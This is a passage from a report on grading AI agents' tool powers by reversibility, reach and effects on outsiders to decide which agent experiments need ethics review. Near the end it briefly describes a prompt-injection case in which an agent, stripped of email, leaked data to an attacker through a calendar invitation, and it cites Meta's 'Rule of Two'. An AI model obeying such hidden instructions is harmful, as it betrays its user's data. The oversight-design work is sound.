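| R1 | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 34 | 30 |

Ratings matched in 58 of 68 cases (85%) at the two ends of the scale, but in only 17 of 80 (21%) in the three middle classes. If the review had sampled each class in proportion to its size in the registry, and each class's match rate had stayed the same, about 74% of all ratings would have matched.

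The review raised 30 of the 31 R1 labels. Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences partly to unstated assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change, who could reverse it and whether to allow for things going wrong. If Ana's agent moves a calendar event, for instance, two graders may disagree mainly because they imagine different calendars. One may assume the calendar is private and choose R1, while the other may assume that six guests have already seen the new time and choose a higher class.

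The two sets of labels agree more often on simpler questions than on the full five classes. They agree on whether a tool has any effect at all for 141 of 148 tools, and on whether it is R4 for 109. About half of the disagreements over R4 are tools that the review moved from R3 to R4. The boundary between "hard to recover" and "irreversible" therefore needs particular care, especially if a trigger treats the two differently.

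### Labels from the tools' makers

A team could avoid some of this work by using labels that toolmakers supply. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets toolmakers mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or able to reach outside systems.

Waghmare and Sufi translated the tool makers' labels into their own classes. Read-only tools became R0. Of the rest, tools that reach outside systems became R4, and tools that stay within a closed system became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. It was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33.

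Some of the mismatches were inevitable because no combination of makers' labels translates into R2. The more serious ones involve 14 tools rated R4 in the registry but R0 or R1 by their makers' labels. A trigger that relied on the makers' labels would probably not flag these tools, though some of the registry's ratings may be wrong.

Many tools have no labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found none on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from randomly chosen servers. Trofimov and Novikov found none on 26.0% of the tools in their much larger collection, but a single publisher had supplied 45% of the collection and filled in every label. Without that publisher, the unlabelled share rises to 47.2%.

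A tool's maker can't know how a team will use it, so the label on a file editor doesn't show whether the team keeps backups or who else reads the files. Labels can help graders spot something they missed, but a reassuring label alone shouldn't lower a grade.

### Models as graders

An AI model could grade hundreds of tools in the time a person takes to grade one, but early results were poor. Zhang and colleagues asked five models, including versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, to rate the overall impact of actions that people had chosen as potentially consequential. The best model matched the human rating 58.4% of the time, while answering "moderate" every time would have matched it 49.3% of the time. The models often overestimated small effects. For example, one version of GPT-4 rated clearing an empty calculator history as significant.

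Newer models did much better on a different test. In July 2026, *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash score 188 records of agents at work on a seven-level severity scale. Their scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The version of alpha used here counts large gaps between scores as worse than small ones.

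The 58% is the share of answers that matched human ratings, while the 0.91 describes how well three models agreed with one another, so the two figures don't show an improvement. The newer models also had an easier set of cases, since half of the records involved no harm. Their instructions defined severity by fairly concrete effects, such as whether an action reached another person, whereas the older models had to predict how comfortable people would be with an action. The newer study also checked the models' scores against those of a rule-based program, and they matched exactly for 86% to 97% of the records, depending on the model. This doesn't show whether people would agree with the scores.

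Graders can also agree closely because they make the same mistake. Three of the records contained escalating sequences of actions, such as sending information to an outsider and then deleting the sent message. All three models scored all of these sequences too low because they rated the worst single action and missed how the actions combined. On the other records, they tended to score too high, mainly because they mistook harmless actions that reached an outsider for part of an attack.

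Other studies found similar strengths and weaknesses:

- Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, had two models judge whether tools were destructive. They agreed on 89% of tools, with a kappa of 0.70. Two people then checked a sample and agreed with the final labels for 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In the other five cases, the models had labelled a harmless or reversible action, such as renaming a project, as destructive.
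- *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared models with the majority view of three people on 200 examples of coding agents' behaviour. The models did well on concrete checks, such as which files an agent had read. They struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions, which required them to track everything it did from start to finish.
- In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three models labelled 523 matching passages from agents' records. Agreement was high on broad kinds of action but lower on finer ones, and all three gave the same broad and fine labels to only 63% of the passages.

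A model can reasonably do the first review of a long list of tools, and a person needs a few minutes to check each false alarm. A person should still work out what the agent could do by combining its powers, because models are most likely to miss something serious there.

### Wording the form

Graders seem most consistent on narrow, factual questions, such as whether a tool changes anything or which files an agent read. They are much less consistent about fine degrees of reversibility and about when someone should step in. A grading form should therefore collect facts, and a written rule should use them to assign the class.

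| Question likely to divide graders | More specific questions |
|---|---|
| Is this action reversible? | Who can restore the earlier state, by what deadline, and has anyone tested it? |
| Is the cost of undoing it acceptable? | What is the most it could cost, and who would pay? |
| Could this affect other people? | Who could receive, lose or appear in anything the agent sends or changes? |
| Is the experiment risky overall? | Which step would you refuse to let the agent take without asking you? |
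| Could small steps add up to something worse? | What is the worst thing the agent could do with everything it can read and every way it can send data out? |

Specific questions also help graders find the source of a disagreement. If one grader writes that nobody else can see the calendar and the other writes that six guests can, they can check who can see it.

None of these studies tested the reach or outsider grades. Reach should be easier to grade consistently than effects on outsiders when a hard limit lets graders calculate an upper bound. Graders have more room to disagree about the outsider grades, which depend on whether someone could realistically learn of a harm and get a remedy. The closest evidence is the 77.9% agreement on how an action affects other people, but it concerned kinds of effect, such as sharing someone's data, and not consent or remedies.

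An institution can test its own form by having two people grade the same 30 proposals separately. Waghmare and Sufi recommend that anyone testing their classes in future define what counts as an effect, give graders enough evidence about each tool and collect the ratings before any discussion. The same precautions would work here. If the graders often disagree on a question, the institution should rewrite it before using the answers to decide which experiments need review.

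## Combining the grades into a review trigger

An agent in an experiment usually has several powers, each with three grades, and a review trigger must combine these grades into one decision. Organisations that already grade agents do this in different ways, and few of them count the people affected.

### What existing schemes measure

Partnership on AI published its grades in September 2025 to help developers decide which agents need close monitoring. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to advise companies. Stanford's *Know Your Risks* explains how the university classifies AI systems before anyone there uses them. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) sort the actions of banks' agents into twelve classes. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* grades harm after a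 run, from L0 (none) to L6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions).

| Scheme | Main measures | Does it count people? | What a high grade leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Stakes, reversibility, and affordances such as lasting memory | No | Real-time monitoring that can halt the agent |
| IMDA | Ten factors, including sensitive data, reversibility and autonomy | No | A person's approval for each high-stakes or irreversible action |
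| Stanford | Data sensitivity, actions, autonomy and reversibility | No, but it asks whether they belong to the university | Human oversight, a data risk assessment, a tested off switch and a yearly review |
| Hsu and colleagues | Twelve classes of action, ordered by reversibility and consequence | Partly, in a separate entry | Stronger evidence of reliability, possibly from an independent assessor |
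| *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* | Privilege, effects on another party, reversibility | No, only whether the agent affected anyone else | Nothing automatic |

Hsu and colleagues come closest to measuring reach. They record a "population scope", the range of parties an agent affects, separately from the class of action, so contacting someone outside the bank is class 7 whether the agent writes to one customer or a million.

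Most of these schemes add safeguards to an agent that is going ahead anyway, but two companies in IMDA's case studies use something closer to a review trigger. MSD, a drug company, ranks its agents on five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest levels go through a light process, those in the middle through an impact assessment, and those at the highest through further review and testing. Dayos, which automates office work, asked three questions about each type of IT request: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. It isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

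These schemes mainly protect the organisation that runs the agent. Stanford's examples are in scope only if they involve administrative data, high-risk data or health information, so a study that uses public data to email hundreds of strangers might be out of scope. A review trigger for agent experiments has to give more weight to effects on outsiders.

### One experiment under four rules

Suppose a team wants to know whether an agent can compile a guide to wheelchair access in restaurants. Over two weeks, the agent can do four things:

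- read restaurants' public websites, with no private data to leak;
- email 50 restaurants a day, or 700 in all, using a fixed question and the team's contact details;
- place up to ten orders for ordinary goods from approved shops, on a $200 prepaid card;
- run code on a machine with an open internet connection.

The table also includes two smaller versions of the email power. The fixed order compares outsider grades first, then reversibility, then reach. Under the joint condition, a power goes to full review if it has T2 or higher and either R3 or higher or N3 or higher.

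| Power | R, N, T | Highest grade | Sum | Place in fixed order | Joint condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with open internet | 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 11 | 1st | Full review |
| 700 emails to strangers | 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 9 | 2nd | Full review |
| One email to one stranger | 4, 1, 2 | 4 | 7 | 3rd | Full review |
| 70 emails to people who opted in | 4, 2, 1 | 4 | 7 | 4th | No review |
| $200 card | 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 | 5th | No review |
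| Web reading | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 6th | No review |

The **highest-grade rule** judges each power by its worst grade. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* similarly classifies an agent as high-risk overall if it scores "high" on any one of twelve measures. The framework also averages the twelve scores, but the average makes no difference under its published thresholds, because an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2, and a single 2 already makes an agent medium-risk.

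Under this rule, good grades can't offset a bad one. But every sent email is R4, so all three email powers tie with each other and with unrestricted code. A team would get no credit for cutting its emails from 700 to one. The rule also undervalues harm to outsiders, because the T scale stops at 3 and a T grade can therefore never outrank an R4.

**Sum.** Adding the grades does separate 700 emails from one. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, uses a sum in its scoring system for weaknesses in AI agents. It gives ten features of the agent, such as autonomy and lasting memory, a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 each. The total then raises the weakness's ordinary severity score:

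*increase* = (10 − *ordinary score*) × (*total* / 10) × *threat multiplier*

The multiplier is 0.97 when someone has published a working attack on the weakness. If such a weakness has an ordinary score of 4 and the agent's features total 5, the score rises by 6 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 2.91, to about 6.9.

OWASP warns users not to average the final scores because they show only an order. The step from 5 to 6 may be larger or smaller than the step from 9 to 10. The formula adds up the ten feature scores even though they have the same problem.

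Adding the grades for reversibility (R), reach (N) and effects on third parties (T) can rank actions wrongly. The sum is 7 both for one email that a stranger never asked for and for 70 emails that people signed up to receive. That would be right only if one step up in reach were exactly as bad as one step up in effects on third parties, and nothing supports that. A sum can also rank a grave case below a routine one. An email that reveals a woman's address to the violent former partner she is hiding from has grades of R=4, N=1 and T=3, which add up to 8, while appointment reminders to 5,000 patients who signed up for them add up to 9.

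A **fixed order** ranks actions by one measure and uses the others only to break ties. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* uses one, grading any harmful action that expands someone's privileges, such as giving an outsider access to files, as L5. Of the remaining harmful actions, those that reach another party are L4, and the rest are L3 if irreversible or L2 if reversible. Harm to someone else therefore ranks above a permanent loss that affects only the user, which is a sensible priority for protecting outsiders.

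The weakness is that later criteria can never outweigh the first. If effects on outsiders come first, one polite email to a stranger ranks above the reminders to 5,000 patients, even if a fault in the reminders could make hundreds of people miss treatment. Putting reach before effects on outsiders fixes that but also ranks the 70 welcome emails above the single unwelcome one. Someone also still has to choose a cut-off to decide which studies need review.

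**Joint condition.** A power needs review under this rule only if it has several worrying features at once. Meta has a rule of this type, called the "Rule of Two", for attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes input that may be untrustworthy;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
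- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs to read untrusted content, access private data and send data externally must be supervised, because a malicious web page could make it leak that data. The page cannot do this if the agent has no private data or no way to send it.

The joint condition in the table is the only one of the four rules that usefully separates the two powers that tie at 7. Under this rule, the 70 emails need no review because their recipients agreed. However, every email is R4, so the rule also requires full committee review of a single email to one stranger, such as a question to a restaurant about its front steps.

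Teams should apply a joint condition to one power at a time. Suppose an agent can erase its own disk, which has no backup (4, 0, 0), and can make refundable bookings at 20 restaurants that don't know about the study (2, 2, 2). Neither power meets the condition. Taking the worst grade on each scale across both would give (4, 2, 2), which does meet it, although no action the agent can take has that profile. Powers that work together, such as reading private files and sending email, need a separate grade for the combination.

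### Cox's critique of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that combines ratings of a harm's likelihood and severity into a priority such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008) examined the mathematical properties of these matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, perhaps fewer than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

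A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Suppose a harm counts as likely if its probability is above 50% and severe if it exceeds $50,000.

| Harm | Chance | Cost | Ratings | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | $51,000 | Likely and severe | $26,010 |
| B | 49% | $100,000 | Unlikely but severe | $49,000 |

The matrix ranks A first, although B is nearly twice as bad on average. Cox found that matrices can do worse than random choice when severe harms tend to be rare and common harms tend to be mild. Agent experiments may well fit that pattern, producing many pointless emails and an occasional dangerous disclosure.

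These errors come from the shape of the table. The blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains why. If risk is probability *x* times impact *y*, all points with the same risk *n* lie on the downward-sloping curve *xy* = *n*, but the borders between cells are horizontal or vertical. Where a curve crosses a border, some points on the lower-rated side therefore have a higher risk than some points on the higher-rated side.

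Cox's minimum standard, "weak consistency", requires everything in the top category to be riskier than everything in the bottom one. A top cell and a bottom cell therefore cannot share an edge, so a matrix needs at least one category in between.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to R, N and T, because none of them is a probability and nobody has shown that multiplying them gives a risk. But Cox's reasoning still rules out adding or multiplying the grades as if they were measurements, and treating two studies with the same result as equally dangerous. It also rules out using the grades to decide how much to spend on each safeguard, since Cox showed that a matrix's categories cannot support such decisions.

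The point about edges also shows a fault in the joint condition, which makes too much depend on one person's consent. The 70 emails to people who opted in need no review, but if one recipient turned out not to have agreed, the grade would rise to T2 and the study would go to the full committee.

Some critics would abandon ordinal grades. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses 24 problems with such matrices and proposes fully quantitative methods instead. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo based on a meeting of experts at Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) also favour numbers where good estimates exist. Where the uncertainty is too large, they recommend working systematically through scenarios of what could go wrong. Most agent experiments call for scenarios for now, because nobody knows how often an agent's actions cause serious harm. Cox's own advice was milder,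 to use matrices cautiously and explain the judgements built into them.

### A middle tier

A brief check by one experienced reviewer, like expedited review under the Common Rule, can serve as the missing category. The version below is an illustration, like the N and T scales.

| Result | Condition | Powers from the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | T2 or T3 with N3 or N4, or T3 with R3 or R4 | 700 emails to strangers, code with open internet |
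| Brief check | Any other power graded T2, T3, N3 or N4 | One email to one stranger |
| No review | Everything else | 70 emails to people who opted in, $200 card, web reading |

Under this rule, the unticked box leads to a brief check. A one-step rise in a single grade can't move a power straight from no review to full review, though a rise in two grades at once can.

The rule also gives reasonable results for other cases. Three hundred test bookings at restaurants that never agreed (2, 3, 2) and the email revealing the woman's address go to full review. Ana's single booking (2, 1, 2) and the reminders to 5,000 patients (4, 4, 1) get a brief check.

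Reversibility matters less here than in most published schemes. Because this scheme classes every message as R4, reversibility changes the result only for T3 powers that affect no more than 100 people. An agent that permanently destroys its own team's files needs no outside review, since the people who lose the files chose to run it.

None of the three grades measures severity. If the 70 people who opted in are patients and the agent tells them how much medicine to take, the grades are still 4, 2 and 1, but a mistake could kill someone. The trigger therefore also needs to send any power that could gravely harm a person to full review, whatever its grades.

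Nobody has tested these cut-offs, and the right ones depend partly on how many reviewers an institution has. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which deals with reviewing agents' actions during a run, recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait and how often reviewers catch planted errors. If the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. A research committee could similarly test whether its form catches a planted proposal, such as one whose "notification tool" can in fact email anyone.

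### Redesigning an experiment to lower its grade

A good trigger reduces the review a team faces when the team makes its experiment safer. The restaurant team, for example, could avoid full review by changing two of its four powers.

| Change | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email only 70 restaurants that have opted in | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 2, 1 | Full review becomes no review |
| Have the mail server block more than seven emails a day | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 2, 2 | Full review becomes a brief check |
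| Disconnect the machine that runs code, and keep a saved copy | 4, 4, 3 | 1, 0, 0 | Full review becomes no review |

The sending cap works because it keeps the total at 98 emails (7 × 14), just within N2. The emails stay at R4 in both redesigns, so neither would lower the combined grade under the highest-grade rule.

Caputo and colleagues describe using safeguards in the same way. Some apply to every system in a tier, and others move a system into a lower tier. It is hard to decide which safeguards should count toward a lower grade. OWASP assumes by default that safeguards don't work. It multiplies the final score by 0.67 if they are strong and the assessor can show that they work in real conditions, by 0.83 if they are partial, and by 1 otherwise. The weakness that scored 6.9 would fall to 4.6 with strong safeguards shown to work, but would stay at 6.9 with untested ones.

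IMDA prefers limits built into the system over instructions in a prompt, and advises organisations to test those limits by attempting forbidden actions before they deploy an agent. The restaurant team, for example, would try to send an eighth email.

Taking away one tool may not prevent a harm that the agent can cause with another. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* tested a defence that removed risky tools, including email, from a GPT-4o mini agent exposed to hidden instructions meant to turn it against its user. The recorded success rate of the attacks fell from 40% to zero. In one run, however, the agent passed the information to the attacker by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark counted this as a successful defence because it checked for an email.

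*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that monitoring and recovery cannot adequately control a harm that is both irreversible and larger than a firm is willing to risk. The firm then has to withhold the permission from the agent or route the action through a separate process with its own authorisation.

Redesign can also prevent a study from answering its question. A team that wants to know how restaurants respond to an unexpected message from an AI can't learn this from restaurants that opted in. That team should keep its original design and go to full review, which can still approve it.

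### When an agent ran experiments on people

Psychologists have already used this kind of separation. Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, built a system of AI agents that proposed hypotheses, designed psychology studies, analysed the data and wrote the papers. It completed three studies, on visual memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images. Each took about 17 hours of computing and cost about $114 on average, not counting roughly $4,500 in payments to participants.

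The researchers limited what the system could do to people. It had to build its studies from two established tasks and a questionnaire, within the limits of its ethics approval. The researchers supplied these as a finished web experiment that included the participant information and consent form. The system chose the number of participants and the age and vision requirements, then wrote code that created a draft study on Prolific, a website for recruiting participants. A person checked the draft and published it for 288 people. Two experimenters monitored messages from participants while the study ran, and the system never had access to anyone's identity.

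Creating a draft that nobody outside the team can see is R1, N0 and T0, so that power would not trigger a review. Publishing the approved study reaches 288 people, which is N3, so it calls for a brief check even though participants who have agreed are not third parties. An ethics committee had to approve the research anyway because it involved human subjects, and a trigger for agents can't replace that requirement.

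An agent that could write and publish any study it chose would need full review. It might recruit hundreds of people for a task that no committee had seen, with a consent form that misdescribed the task, so they would not have agreed to what happened to them.

The system in this experiment could publish a draft with a single call to Prolific, but Wehr and colleagues added a manual step so that a person would check the settings and keep the study within its approval. A reviewer of a similar proposal should ask whether the agent's login allows it to publish. If it does, the manual step is only an instruction that the agent could ignore, and the grade should include publishing.

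Only the first study recruited participants. The other two tested new hypotheses on the same data, so they exposed no one else to the agent. But this limited the third study to the 277 of the original 288 participants who had provided usable data, about half the 566 that the system had calculated the study needed.

### Unknown tools and changes during a study

Some tools can't be graded because there is too little evidence. When Waghmare and Sufi checked their registry, they left two tools unrated for this reason, both from the payments company Stripe. One set up a recipient for payments and the other converted currency.

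Leaving an unknown grade blank is more honest than guessing, but the trigger still needs a rule for blanks. Hsu and colleagues give an agent the status "unprofiled" if its limits, its permitted actions or what happens when it fails are unspecified. The organisation then has to fix the gap, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly keeps a person involved when an action is new or confidence is low, even where automated rules handle routine cases.

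A research team could write "unknown" on the form and require full review of the tool until someone has tested it on a sealed copy. This is better than writing "R4" because it shows reviewers that the problem is missing information. Removing the tool is often the easiest solution.

Changes during a study raise a similar problem. Hsu and colleagues would attach to each approval a list of changes that cancel it. These include a more consequential kind of action, the loss of an important safeguard, a new way for agents to delegate to one another, and a new model that might behave differently from the one tested. Other changes would require only a partial retest, and some would not affect the approval.

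Suppose the restaurant study's team decides in the second week that the agent should also telephone restaurants. The agent can keep using its approved powers while someone grades the new one. If the team replaces the model instead, the recorded grades stay the same, but the team should test the agent's limits again with the new model.

A team can easily miss what OWASP calls a "silent upgrade", in which a supplier adds an AI agent to software that an organisation approved years earlier. The agent inherits the software's permissions, and nobody reviews it because the software was already approved. If the restaurant team's email service gained an assistant that could send messages by itself, the cap of seven messages a day might not cover it. Checking suppliers' update notices each week would catch some of these changes, and turning off automatic updates during the study would prevent others.

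### Gaming the grades

People tend to stay just below any published cut-off. A team that planned to email 120 strangers may settle for 100 to avoid full review. This is fine if the team really stops at 100, because 20 fewer people get an unwanted email. Splitting 700 emails into seven "separate" studies of 100 is harmful, because each study then needs only a brief check. Reviewers can prevent this by adding up the emails from all runs for the same project, whoever launches them.

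Teams may also overstate their safeguards. Hsu and colleagues address this by grading an agent on evidence of how people use it, not only on its settings. If a bank says a person approves every important action, the approval log has to show that people take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If they approve everything by reflex, the agent is graded at a more autonomous level, whatever its settings require. If a policy says an agent can only read data but its login also lets it make changes, the record has to show the conflict.

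A committee could ask for similar evidence, such as the mail server's actual limit or a list of what each login permits. This evidence takes a few minutes to provide and is much harder to distort than a written description. Some dishonest teams will still avoid review, as they can with any form. But without grades, each team would decide for itself whether its study needed review, which is easier to abuse.

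### When context defeats the list

A more serious objection is that danger depends on details that no list of powers can include. For a single calendar tool, *Do I Need the Cloud?* puts adding a private event in its second-lowest tier, moving a meeting and notifying everyone one tier higher, and cancelling an outside organiser's meeting in the highest. Danger also depends on who receives a message, and Shang and colleagues judge people's vulnerability by age, technical knowledge and relative power.

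The grades already reflect some of this context, because they apply to a power as a particular team has set it up. An email account that can only send a fixed question to 70 willing recipients gets different grades from an unrestricted one. The main things the grades leave out are the people the agent will deal with and its goal, which made the difference in the AI Village's kindness week. The form should therefore include questions about what the team will tell the agent to achieve and whether any of the people affected are especially vulnerable. Reviewers should also be free to raise or lower the level of review if they give a written reason.

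This helps only with studies that reach a reviewer. If an unusual detail makes a study dangerous but its grades are low, nobody on the committee will see it. Dayos had the same problem with the 60% of requests that its agent handles alone, so a reviewer checks a sample of them every two weeks. Dayos can correct the mistakes it finds because every action in that group is reversible. A research committee that sampled its unreviewed studies would sometimes find harm too late to undo it, since the rule lets some R4 powers through. It would do better to sample studies that have registered but not yet started.
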